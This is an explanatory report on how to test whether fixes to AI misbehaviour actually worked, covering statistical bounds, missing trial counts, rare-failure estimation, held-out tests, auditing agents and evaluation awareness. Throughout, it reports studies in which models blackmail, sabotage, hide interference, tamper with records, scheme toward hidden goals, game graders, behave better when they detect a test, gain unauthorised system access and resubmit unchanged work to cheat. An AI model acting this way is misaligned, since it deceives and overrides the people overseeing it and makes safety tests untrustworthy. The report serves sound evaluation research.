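A tester who cannot run enough prompts can look for trials more likely to expose a failed repair. Red-teamers, people who deliberately try to provoke a harmful response, can adapt each attempt to the last. In Kaur's invented example, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the system is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. Producing the same shift with clean prompts would take about 4,400 of them when comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

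That campaign counts as one trial even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers before it. To know that the campaign would succeed 90% of the time, the tester has to try it on a positive control, a system known to have the behaviour. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never publish how often their tests detect the behaviour in them. The 10% figure is harder to establish, because measuring it requires systems known to be acceptable.

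### Behaviours that take several steps

An agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) may have to complete several steps before it does any harm. Evaluators sometimes test each step separately by starting the agent at a prepared point. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out what a clean record on such tests implies about a long series of attempts.

How many clean trials are enough depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose a task has k steps, each attempt at a step has a small probability p of succeeding, and the agent makes B such attempts in total. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about Bp^k. If it keeps its progress, the chance is about (Bp)^k / k!, which grows much faster as B increases.

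Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a published evaluation from 2024, in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four steps. They asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing all four steps might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 attempts if failures erase all progress (185 with a computer-assisted proof), and 10 if they erase none. An agent that can save its files and resume later is closer to the second case, so forty failed runs would cover very few attempts.

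Both figures assume that, whatever has happened before, the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was from the prepared starting point. The evaluation does not test this assumption, which fails if the agent learns from its mistakes or if some hidden condition, such as a leaked password, makes every step easy at once. The agent could also find a route that skips the tested steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Højmark and others that estimates built from separate steps can understate how often an agent completes the whole task.

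### Published zeros without a denominator

When a developer reports that a behaviour never occurred in testing, outsiders can calculate an upper bound on its rate only if the developer also publishes the number of trials. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) searched documents from January 2025 to August 2026 for one zero or near-zero safety claim from each of eight AI developers.

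Three of the selected claims included a count. OpenAI reported 0 successes in 10 runs of one task, Anthropic 0 of 4 challenges solved, and Google DeepMind 0 of 13. OpenAI counted runs, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind counted challenges that a model could attempt up to 30 times. If every run or challenge were an independent random draw, the 95% upper bounds on the success rate would be 26%, 53% and 21%. Hand-picked challenges are not a random sample, so even these high bounds are weak evidence about tasks outside the set.

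The selected claims from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had no denominator. Microsoft, for example, reported a 0% defect rate for self-harm content without saying how many answers it tested or how it rounded the figure. If it rounded to the nearest whole percent, the measured rate could have been almost 0.5%. Singh found no qualifying document from the eighth developer, Mistral. The audit covers only one claim per developer, chosen by a fixed rule, so it does not show how common missing denominators are. The developers may also have given the denominators elsewhere.

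Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. Even with both numbers, it can be unclear what counts as a trial. According to the report on Anthropic's Claude 2, the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report does not give the number of those that were harmful. A reader can calculate a rate per prompt, with a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

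The problem also affects tests unrelated to safety. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits claims about models made smaller and cheaper to run. It could not assess 5 of the 16 eligible claims, 4 of them because the publication lacked a sample size, a baseline or any usable numbers. One of the claims seemed to rest on about 728 cases, close to the 742 that the planned calculation would have required, but there was no baseline to compare them with.

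A usable report of a clean result gives the number of separate cases, the number of runs of each, and the number of failures counted in the same unit. It also gives the upper bound on the failure rate with its confidence level, any allowance for correlation between trials, and the result of the same test on a system known to have the behaviour.

### Estimating rates too rare to observe

Several methods can estimate a rare failure rate with far fewer trials than the rule of three would require. They get more information from each trial or make failures more common during the test, and each adds its own assumptions.

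In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the riskiest queries. They estimate the probability p that each query will produce the behaviour, rather than recording only whether a reply is harmful, and convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the small probabilities. Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit a line through the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate, for example, the risk of the worst query in 100,000.

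They tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They often measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, rather than of any useful instruction, because it was quicker to compute. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability of harmful output for the riskiest query in simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

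The method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as those in real use. It does not cover attackers who change their approach after each refusal. It also works only if risk increases gradually from one query to the next. If a repaired model misbehaves only when a prompt contains an unusual phrase, and no test query comes close to that phrase, the ten highest scores will not reveal the problem.

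Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into several more common ones. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts and keep those that produce the most severe responses. They then generate similar prompts whose responses are at least as severe, keep the worst of those, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, responses as severe as those left after five stages would come from about 1 in 100,000 of the original random prompts. The researchers made estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, using only the models' replies.

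This method works only if the behaviour comes in degrees. Eshra and colleagues studied overlong answers and repetitive text, which software can score easily. It would be harder to grade how close a polite refusal came to giving bomb-making instructions. Their prompts are also artificial strings of words derived from another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed depending on which model's vocabulary they used. They therefore warn against treating the probabilities as how often the behaviour would occur in real use. For judging a repair, the method is better suited to comparing two versions of a system on the same artificial prompts.

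Angell and colleagues use importance sampling: they draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then correct for the difference in how likely the two versions are to give each answer. For example, the unsafe version might give a certain harmful answer one time in ten, and the real model one time in 10,000. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer would appear about 50 times. Each appearance counts as a thousandth of an instance, because the real model is a thousand times less likely to produce it. The estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 samples had come from the real model, the answer probably wouldn't have appeared at all.

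The researchers made their unsafe versions by adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples for each request, so it cannot confirm the method's accuracy for rates far below 1 in 10,000. The tester needs access to the model's parameters and an accurate grader. Each estimate applies to one exact request, and harmless changes of wording sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude.

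A tester judging a repair already has another unsafe version to sample from, the unrepaired model. If the two versions still produce similar text, the tester could reweight the old model's failures to estimate how likely the new one is to repeat them. This method could easily miss a new kind of failure that the repair introduced, because the old model would rarely or never produce it.

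## Testing beyond the cases used for the repair

A statistical bound covers only the kind of case the tester ran. Developers usually build a repair from particular examples of the fault, and a system can learn to handle those examples while still misbehaving in other cases. If the test consists of similar examples, the system will pass whether or not it still misbehaves elsewhere.

### Repairing simulated blackmail

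In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes resorted to blackmail in a simulation. The model worked as an agent in a fictional company, where it learned that someone planned to shut it down and came across damaging personal information about that person.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three invented scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs. The researchers first tried training it on cases like the test. They had Claude write scenarios with a similar structure and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate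 only to 15%.

The researchers then kept the same kind of scenario but improved the responses. They gave the model extra instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules while it wrote the responses, then deleted those instructions before training. In these transcripts, the assistant tended to explain why the unethical option was wrong instead of just passing over it. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

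Training on cases like the test appeared to work in the three scenarios, but it did not reduce misconduct in Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without much reducing it.

A smaller and very different dataset worked better. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice from the assistant, which has nothing at stake and no opportunity to blackmail anyone. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these conversations lowered the rate in the three scenarios as much as 85 million tokens of imitation scenarios did, and the resulting model had the best overall score on the audit. An improvement is better evidence that the repair changed something general when the test does not resemble the training data. The audit is more reliable evidence than the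 three scenarios, because the researchers used scores on those scenarios to compare many datasets.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, the rate was 19%. A developer who reports only the number of corrective examples has therefore given little evidence that the repair worked.

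Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on imitation scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the imitation scenarios.

Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the whole set of blackmail-type evaluations. Kutasov and colleagues say that this describes its performance on the current tests and does not guarantee safety in every situation. They cannot rule out harmful autonomous actions in scenarios their evaluations don't cover, and they say their auditing is not yet good enough to exclude scenarios in which the model would choose to do something catastrophic.

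### Cues from the original training

A tester can also miss a behaviour by leaving out a small feature of the context in which the system learned it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional misalignment*, using models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They started from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad conduct begins to misbehave more broadly. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also lie about facts or give dangerous medical advice.

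The tests covered three proposed repairs. The first dilutes the bad training examples with good ones. The second trains the model on good conversations afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour expected or acceptable, to make the model less likely to learn it as its normal character. The tests also included a related dataset in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

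In the main experiments, the researchers asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. They asked the questions with and without a cue from the bad training data. When that data was insecure code, the cue was an instruction to put the answer in a programming template. The instruction contained nothing harmful, and GPT-4o without the bad training gave no misaligned answers when given the same instruction.

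| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching purposes | near zero | 7.1% |

The cues were sometimes hard to predict. In one experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, the researchers used inoculation prompting against a persona based on Hitler, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The models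 almost never claimed to be Hitler without an instruction, but they nearly always did with that one, and some also did when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

These repairs often eliminated the behaviour under ordinary prompts, and they lowered its rate under prompts with a cue. Training on good conversations afterwards left much less of the behaviour than dilution did. The experiments were small and artificial, and the researchers chose the bad data themselves. Repeated training runs gave very different results. One harmless instruction about role-play brought out the Hitler persona in up to 90% of answers from some copies of the model and in none from others, so a tester has to examine the copy that people will use.

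Running more random prompts is a poor way to find a fault of this kind. Suppose the cue appears in one of every 1,000 ordinary prompts, and the model misbehaves in 22.3% of its answers to prompts with the cue and never otherwise. A tester would need about 13,400 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, but a tester who knew the cue and put it in every prompt would need only 12.

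To find the cue, the tester has to know where the behaviour came from. OpenAI traced its models' goblin metaphors to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, so a test of that repair should include the Nerdy instructions. An outside tester usually depends on the developer for this information, and should ask for samples of the data or tasks that produced the fault. If nobody knows the origin, the tester can reasonably use the contexts in which the unrepaired version misbehaved most often.

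MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar gap in 2025 in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. After safety training on chat conversations, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues treat that result as an earlier case of conditional misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues give a related explanation for the blackmail. Nearly all the safety training Anthropic gave Claude 4 consisted of chat without tools. They think that in unfamiliar agentic situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AI from its original training text, including science fiction.

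Anthropic has since broadened that training. In one experiment, adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat exercises made the model improve slightly but significantly faster on the misconduct scenarios, even though the tools were useless for the exercises. In another, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through further training that rewarded harmless behaviour.

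In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) had less success with a similar approach on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Two of their three versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model in the blackmail-type evaluation. The researchers then rewarded the models, including the original, for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The versions with the extra training learned this more slowly than the original, but ended up answering such requests about as often. The paper also cites other work in which some repairs mostly survived further training, while others faded or disappeared after a small amount of conflicting data. A developer that trains a repaired model further should therefore repeat the tests.

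### Choosing the test cases

These findings suggest five kinds of test case. The examples below apply them to repairs meant to stop an AI system from blackmailing people and a self-driving car from driving past stopped school buses.

| Kind of case | AI agent | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Near variants | The same dilemma in another company, with different people and a different secret | Another model of bus, at dusk or in rain |
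| Far variants | A long, routine task during which the agent happens to find private information | A bus partly hidden by a lorry on the far side of a junction |
| Cues from the context in which the behaviour was learned | A dramatic, story-like situation in which the AI has another name | Any situation in which the car calculates that it is blocking a priority vehicle |
| Other harms of the same kind | Sabotage, fraud or hiding a change from a supervisor | Driving past a crossing guard or into the path of a fire engine |
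| Open-ended search | Another model invents situations and adapts them to the agent's responses | A simulator varies the traffic until the car moves off |

Close variants of the examples used in the repair show whether the system has learned more than those exact examples. Testers should change one feature at a time where they can, so that a failure points to its cause. When Kutasov and colleagues changed only the AI's name in the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under other names than as "Claude". Testing only with the name "Claude" would have underestimated the problem.

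Far variants keep the choice that matters and change nearly everything else. A system that passes near variants but fails far ones has probably learned to recognise a type of scenario. If a system fails mainly on cases that contain a cue from the old behaviour's original context, the repair may have confined the behaviour to that context.

The people judging the repair have to decide in advance which other harms count as failures. A model that stops blackmailing people but starts falsifying records has stopped the target behaviour if that was defined as blackmail, but not if it was defined as "harming people to reach a goal".

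Each kind of case needs its own count and its own upper bound. Suppose a tester runs 450 near variants and 50 far ones without seeing the behaviour. The upper bound is 0.6% for all 500 together, but 5.8% for the far variants alone. Reporting only the first figure would hide how little the tester knows about unfamiliar situations.

Testers should run the unrepaired version on the same cases. The set also needs harmless cases that resemble the harmful ones, because otherwise an agent that refuses every task would pass a test for blackmail.

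### Searching with auditing agents

People who write tests can include only the situations they think of. An auditing agent is a language model that looks for situations they missed. It receives a description of a possible fault, invents a situation, plays the people and computer systems in it, and responds to whatever the tested model does. A second model, the judge, then reads the transcript and grades it. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri works this way. Anthropic also describes abstractive red-teaming, a method that searches for categories of user request that reliably cause unwanted behaviour.

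In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test 14 models from six developers. They wrote the scenarios themselves, ran them with Petri's auditing agent, and revised them after reading the transcripts. In these simulations, some models secretly altered work they objected to, helped a user conceal fraud, gave false labels when grading other models, or helped an employee pass confidential information to outsiders.

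In the scenario about altered work, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 0% on the earlier blackmail-type evaluations, interfered in 8 of 20 runs, although it told the team each time. It also tampered with company records in 2 of 20 runs of the fraud scenario. The blackmail repair may still have worked, but the earlier 0% did not mean that the model would always stay within its authority.

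Each of these rates comes from 20 runs of one scenario. By the zero-failure bound, a model with no instance in 20 runs could still have a rate of nearly 14%. In the first scenario, ten of the 12 models tested never hid their interference, in a total of 200 runs. Pooling those runs gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the ten models' average rate, but any one of them could have a rate near 14%.

The rates also don't measure how often the misconduct happens in real use, because the researchers kept the scenarios that produced it. They developed each scenario against only some of the models, so a low rate for another model may mean only that nobody looked for the version that would affect it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 never leaked information directly in 20 runs of the final whistleblowing scenario, but it had done so in earlier drafts, in which a human character played a more active part.

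This kind of selection can make a useless repair look effective. Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios 20 times each, and the model's true rate of misbehaviour is 10% in all of them. By chance, the worst scenario will typically show about 6 failures in 20, or 30%. If the tester runs that scenario again after a repair that did nothing, the observed rate will usually fall back towards 10%. To avoid this mistake, the tester should rerun the old version alongside the new one and discard the runs used to choose the scenario.

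Replaying old scenarios also favours the repaired model if their details were tailored to its predecessor. The tester should run a fresh search on the repaired model, with the same time and number of attempts that it took to find faults in the old one. Running the search several times on the unrepaired model, as a positive control, shows how often it finds a fault that is known to be there.

The judge can also distort the results. Lynch and colleagues gave judges transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had complied. They told the judges that a "non-compliant" label would help to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of its answers, but in only 3.3% when the researchers reversed the stated consequence. With the original consequence, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which graded the 20-run tests,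 was wrong 11.1% of the time. These results are not a fair ranking of judges, because every transcript showed a Claude model refusing over an issue that Claude models tend to care about. But they are a good reason for testers to keep the consequences of a label out of the judge's instructions, and to have people check a sample of the labels.

Extensive auditing can still miss serious faults. In 2026 four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. It has since added such tests and expects that other gaps remain.

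In a simulation of the most serious incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models misbehaved in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement, partly because the models always said the setting was simulated before they did harm, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The simulation is also a close variant of an incident the company already knew about.

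### Tests that guided the repair

A held-out test consists of cases that nobody used to make the repair or to choose between versions of the system. Once a developer has used a test for either purpose, passing it is weaker evidence that the behaviour has stopped.

Choosing between versions by their test results can make the test misleading, even if no version was trained on it. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of a model, each of which misbehaves in 0.6% of cases. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing all 500 cases in a test. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%. That chance would be smaller if the versions tended to fail on the same cases, as versions of one model often do. The developer can then release a version that passed and report 500 clean trials, although it is no better than the other 19. Testing only the chosen version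 on 500 fresh cases would bring the risk of a false clearance back to 5%.

Training on the test cases changes how the system behaves in those cases. A narrow repair and a general one will then both pass, so the result cannot show which one the training produced. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score has this weakness. Training on cases that resemble the test causes the same problem to a lesser degree.

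Developers should still use what they know about a fault to repair it. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one particular trick for getting around a model's safeguards. The developer then needs other cases to show that the repair worked. In practice, this means keeping one set of cases for making the repair, a second for choosing between versions, and a third for the final test.

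Someone other than the repair team should keep the final set of test cases. All variants of one scenario should go into the same set; otherwise, the final set will contain near copies of the training cases. Publication can also spoil a test, since models learn from text on the internet. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the data for that training could not have included descriptions of it.

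If the developer studies the cases the system failed in the final test, those cases become part of the next repair, and the next test needs new ones. The tester can limit this by revealing only whether the system passed, but repeated attempts still raise the chance that a useless repair will pass. If each useless repair has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, a developer who makes five attempts has a 23% chance of passing at least once. Whoever judges the repair therefore needs to know how many attempts came before it.

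### Ten repairs by automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, kept most of these purposes apart. They used AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that would repair ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattery, invented facts and giving in to prompts designed to get around safeguards. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and received scores on three to five benchmarks for every method they tried.

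The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the unrepaired model and a perfect result. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark didn't improve. According to Anthropic's public summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception. If a model had deceived people in 40% of cases on a benchmark, closing 85% of the gap would leave it deceiving them in 6%. They counted a fault as mitigated when the model did better than before the repair, a much weaker standard than requiring the fault's rate to fall below a threshold fixed in advance.

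For each fault, the researchers held out one benchmark, using the computer's operating system to block the agents' access to it. For all ten faults, the method that ranked first on the visible benchmarks also improved on the unrepaired model's score on the hidden one. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, which fits Anthropic's experience with the blackmail scenarios.

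The blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, lists the hidden benchmarks, some of which were closer to the visible ones than others. The hidden cases for power-seeking were other games from a collection that the agents were already optimising for. Those for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, involved a new format and an agent with tools. Success on the prompt-injection cases is therefore stronger evidence that a repair generalises.

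The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so it was no longer held out for those methods. They acknowledge this and treat Petri, which played no part in the choice, as the real test. Under Petri, the repaired models did better than the unrepaired ones on almost every fault and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. The researchers did not check whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

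In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It raised the early version's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Sonnet 5 was optimising for Petri itself, the result shows that it could raise that score, but not how the model would do on an audit that had played no part in its training.

The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in case noise raised its score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result. But even without cheating, picking the best of about 150 noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is.

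Anthropic's summary says the repairs worked "without degrading capabilities", while the paper says they "largely" preserved capabilities. On an instruction-following test, models repaired with the reported method scored lower than the unrepaired model for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The study's capability check accepted these drops because, with only 200 test prompts, it could reliably reject only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in ability but cannot show that ability is unchanged.

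## When the system can tell it is being tested

A test of a repaired system is evidence about real use only if the system behaves the same way in the test as it does in real use. Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and some behave better when they recognise a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model puts it into words.

Suppose a repaired model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but misbehaves at a rate u when it does not. If it recognises a share a of the test runs, its rate in the test is (1 − a)u. After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on that rate is 0.1%, so the upper bound on u is 0.1% / (1 − a). This is 0.2% if the model recognised half of the runs, 1% if it recognised 90%, and 10% if it recognised 99%. If it recognised all of them, the test puts no limit on u. Ten times as many clean runs would make these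 three bounds ten times smaller, but without knowing a, the tester still wouldn't know which one applied.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that signs of test awareness in GPT-5.2 were roughly 100 to 1,000 times more common in traditional alignment tests than in real traffic. Test awareness would matter less if it were just as common in real use.

Newer models are also better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The benchmark measures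 only how well a model can recognise tests when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. Kaplan cites work by Nayan and others in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, if it takes a harmful action because it has concluded that the consequences aren't real. Either way, the test no longer measures what it was meant to. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was in a test.

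### Training models not to scheme

Training a model to stop a behaviour can make it more aware that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found this when they tried to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to scheme (covertly pursue unintended goals). Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describe the experiment.

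The researchers counted covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They gave the models a short set of written rules, the first of which forbids covert actions and strategic deception, and trained them to reason about the rules before acting. The training scenarios covered only one kind of covert behaviour, secretly breaking rules. The researchers tested the trained models on 26 evaluations containing more than 180 scenarios, including opportunities for sabotage, cheating and deliberate underperformance. Different researchers had built these evaluations independently, so the test went well beyond the training scenarios.

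| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, before and after training | 13.0% → 0.4% | 8.7% → 0.3% |
| Runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test, before and after | 2.3% → 4.5% | 0.9% → 5.5% |

Covert actions fell by a factor of about 30, but stated awareness of being tested rose over the same training. To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited o3's chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. Covert actions became more common when they removed passages about being tested and rarer when they inserted them. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning and kept the scenario the same.

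The effect was not uniform. The models sometimes guessed the purpose of a test correctly and misbehaved anyway.

### How much of the fall awareness explains

Both organisations say awareness may explain part of the fall, but neither gives a figure in its announcement. If both pairs of published rates cover the same runs, they limit how much of the fall *stated* awareness could explain.

After training, o3 mentioned a test in 4.5% of runs. Even if all of those runs would otherwise have contained a covert action, the rate would have been 4.9% instead of 0.4%. Stated awareness can therefore account for at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which covert actions fell, or about 36%. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points, or about 65%.

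The true shares are probably much smaller. If the runs with stated awareness would otherwise have shown the behaviour only as often as the untrained model did on average, awareness would explain about 5% of the fall for o3 and 6% for o4-mini. The shares could be larger if the models mostly recognised the test in the scenarios most likely to produce the behaviour.

So at least 64% of the fall for o3, and 35% for o4-mini, must have some other explanation. It could be a real change in disposition or awareness of being tested that the models did not write down. The figures put no limit on unwritten awareness, so it could in principle explain all of the remainder.

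Other results from the same experiment suggest that the training did reduce deception, but by less than the 30-fold figure implies. On a separate set of conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, deception fell by a little over half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI cautions that it measured this differently, so the two results are not directly comparable. It does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller, and mentions the model's awareness of being tested as one possible reason.

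The researchers also gave a copy of o4-mini a hidden goal, to sabotage a successor called GPT-5, before putting it through the anti-scheming training. The training largely suppressed the goal, but further red-teaming found cases of the model pursuing it. They had not built this model to resist its training, so it was a relatively easy case.

Awareness of being tested can also rise without safety training. In an experimental OpenAI training run aimed only at making a model more capable, the share of test runs with stated awareness rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Training a repaired model further may therefore make an old test less informative.

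### Reasoning about the grader

A model may adjust its behaviour to a test just by considering who will check its work, even if it has not decided that it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied this wider kind of reasoning, in which a model thinks about grading or oversight that the scenario does not mention. In their examples, one model considers whether hidden tests would catch its workaround, and another works out which survey answers would earn the most reward.

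They followed the habit through part of o3's training, before any safety training, and then compared the last version from that stage with the one OpenAI released. The comparison came out differently in different scenarios:

| Scenario | Metagaming | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can falsify logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| An agent learns that a high score will block its deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

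In the log scenario, misconduct almost disappeared, and so did the reasoning about graders that might have made this result suspect. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its reasoning about graders. They were working on methods to distinguish the two.

At the start, 54.9% of runs contained metagaming and 95.2% contained misconduct, so at least 50.1% contained both. More than nine in ten of the runs with metagaming therefore also involved misconduct, which means that thinking about graders was not enough to make that earlier version behave well. If metagaming that the model did not write down explains its later good behaviour, the model must also have changed its view of what the graders wanted. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think this change is plausible because a model may adjust its guess about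 what a scenario rewards more easily than it acquires a new motive.

A tester can look for such guesses by changing what a scenario appears to reward. In the deployment scenario, the researchers reversed the rule so that a *low* score would block deployment. Awareness did not rise significantly during the capability training under this rule, although it had under the original one. If a repaired model's conduct changes whenever the apparent reward does, its good behaviour probably depends on its beliefs about grading, and it may fail in real use whenever it concludes that nobody is checking.

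### More realistic scenarios

The most obvious response is to make tests harder to recognise. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) modified Petri, the auditing tool described earlier, to do this in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. Before each step of an audit, a copy of the tested model flags anything in the auditor's draft that looks artificial, the auditor revises the draft, and the copy picks the most realistic version.

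They then showed the tested model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. The method raised that share from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Running coding models inside the software that developers normally use with them, such as Claude Code, also made the audits more realistic, but the models could still usually pick them out.

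More realistic scenarios also changed what the models did wrong. Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harm hidden inside routine work. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less, mostly because the new scenarios no longer provoked it into drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. The audits had drifted further from their instructions, especially for GPT-5.5. A lower rate of the target behaviour in a more realistic test may therefore mean only that the scenario no longer gives the model an opportunity for it. Running the unrepaired version in the same scenarios would show whether this is the case.

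Models can recognise some tests by their subject, however carefully the tester builds the setting. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a close imitation of Claude Code built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When the imitation ran ordinary coding tasks, three Claude models struggled to distinguish the transcripts from the institute's own real usage, and the most accurate was right 62% of the time. But when the scenario offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the models could still identify the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly finds that awareness depends on how plausible the task is, rather than on how realistic the scenario looks.

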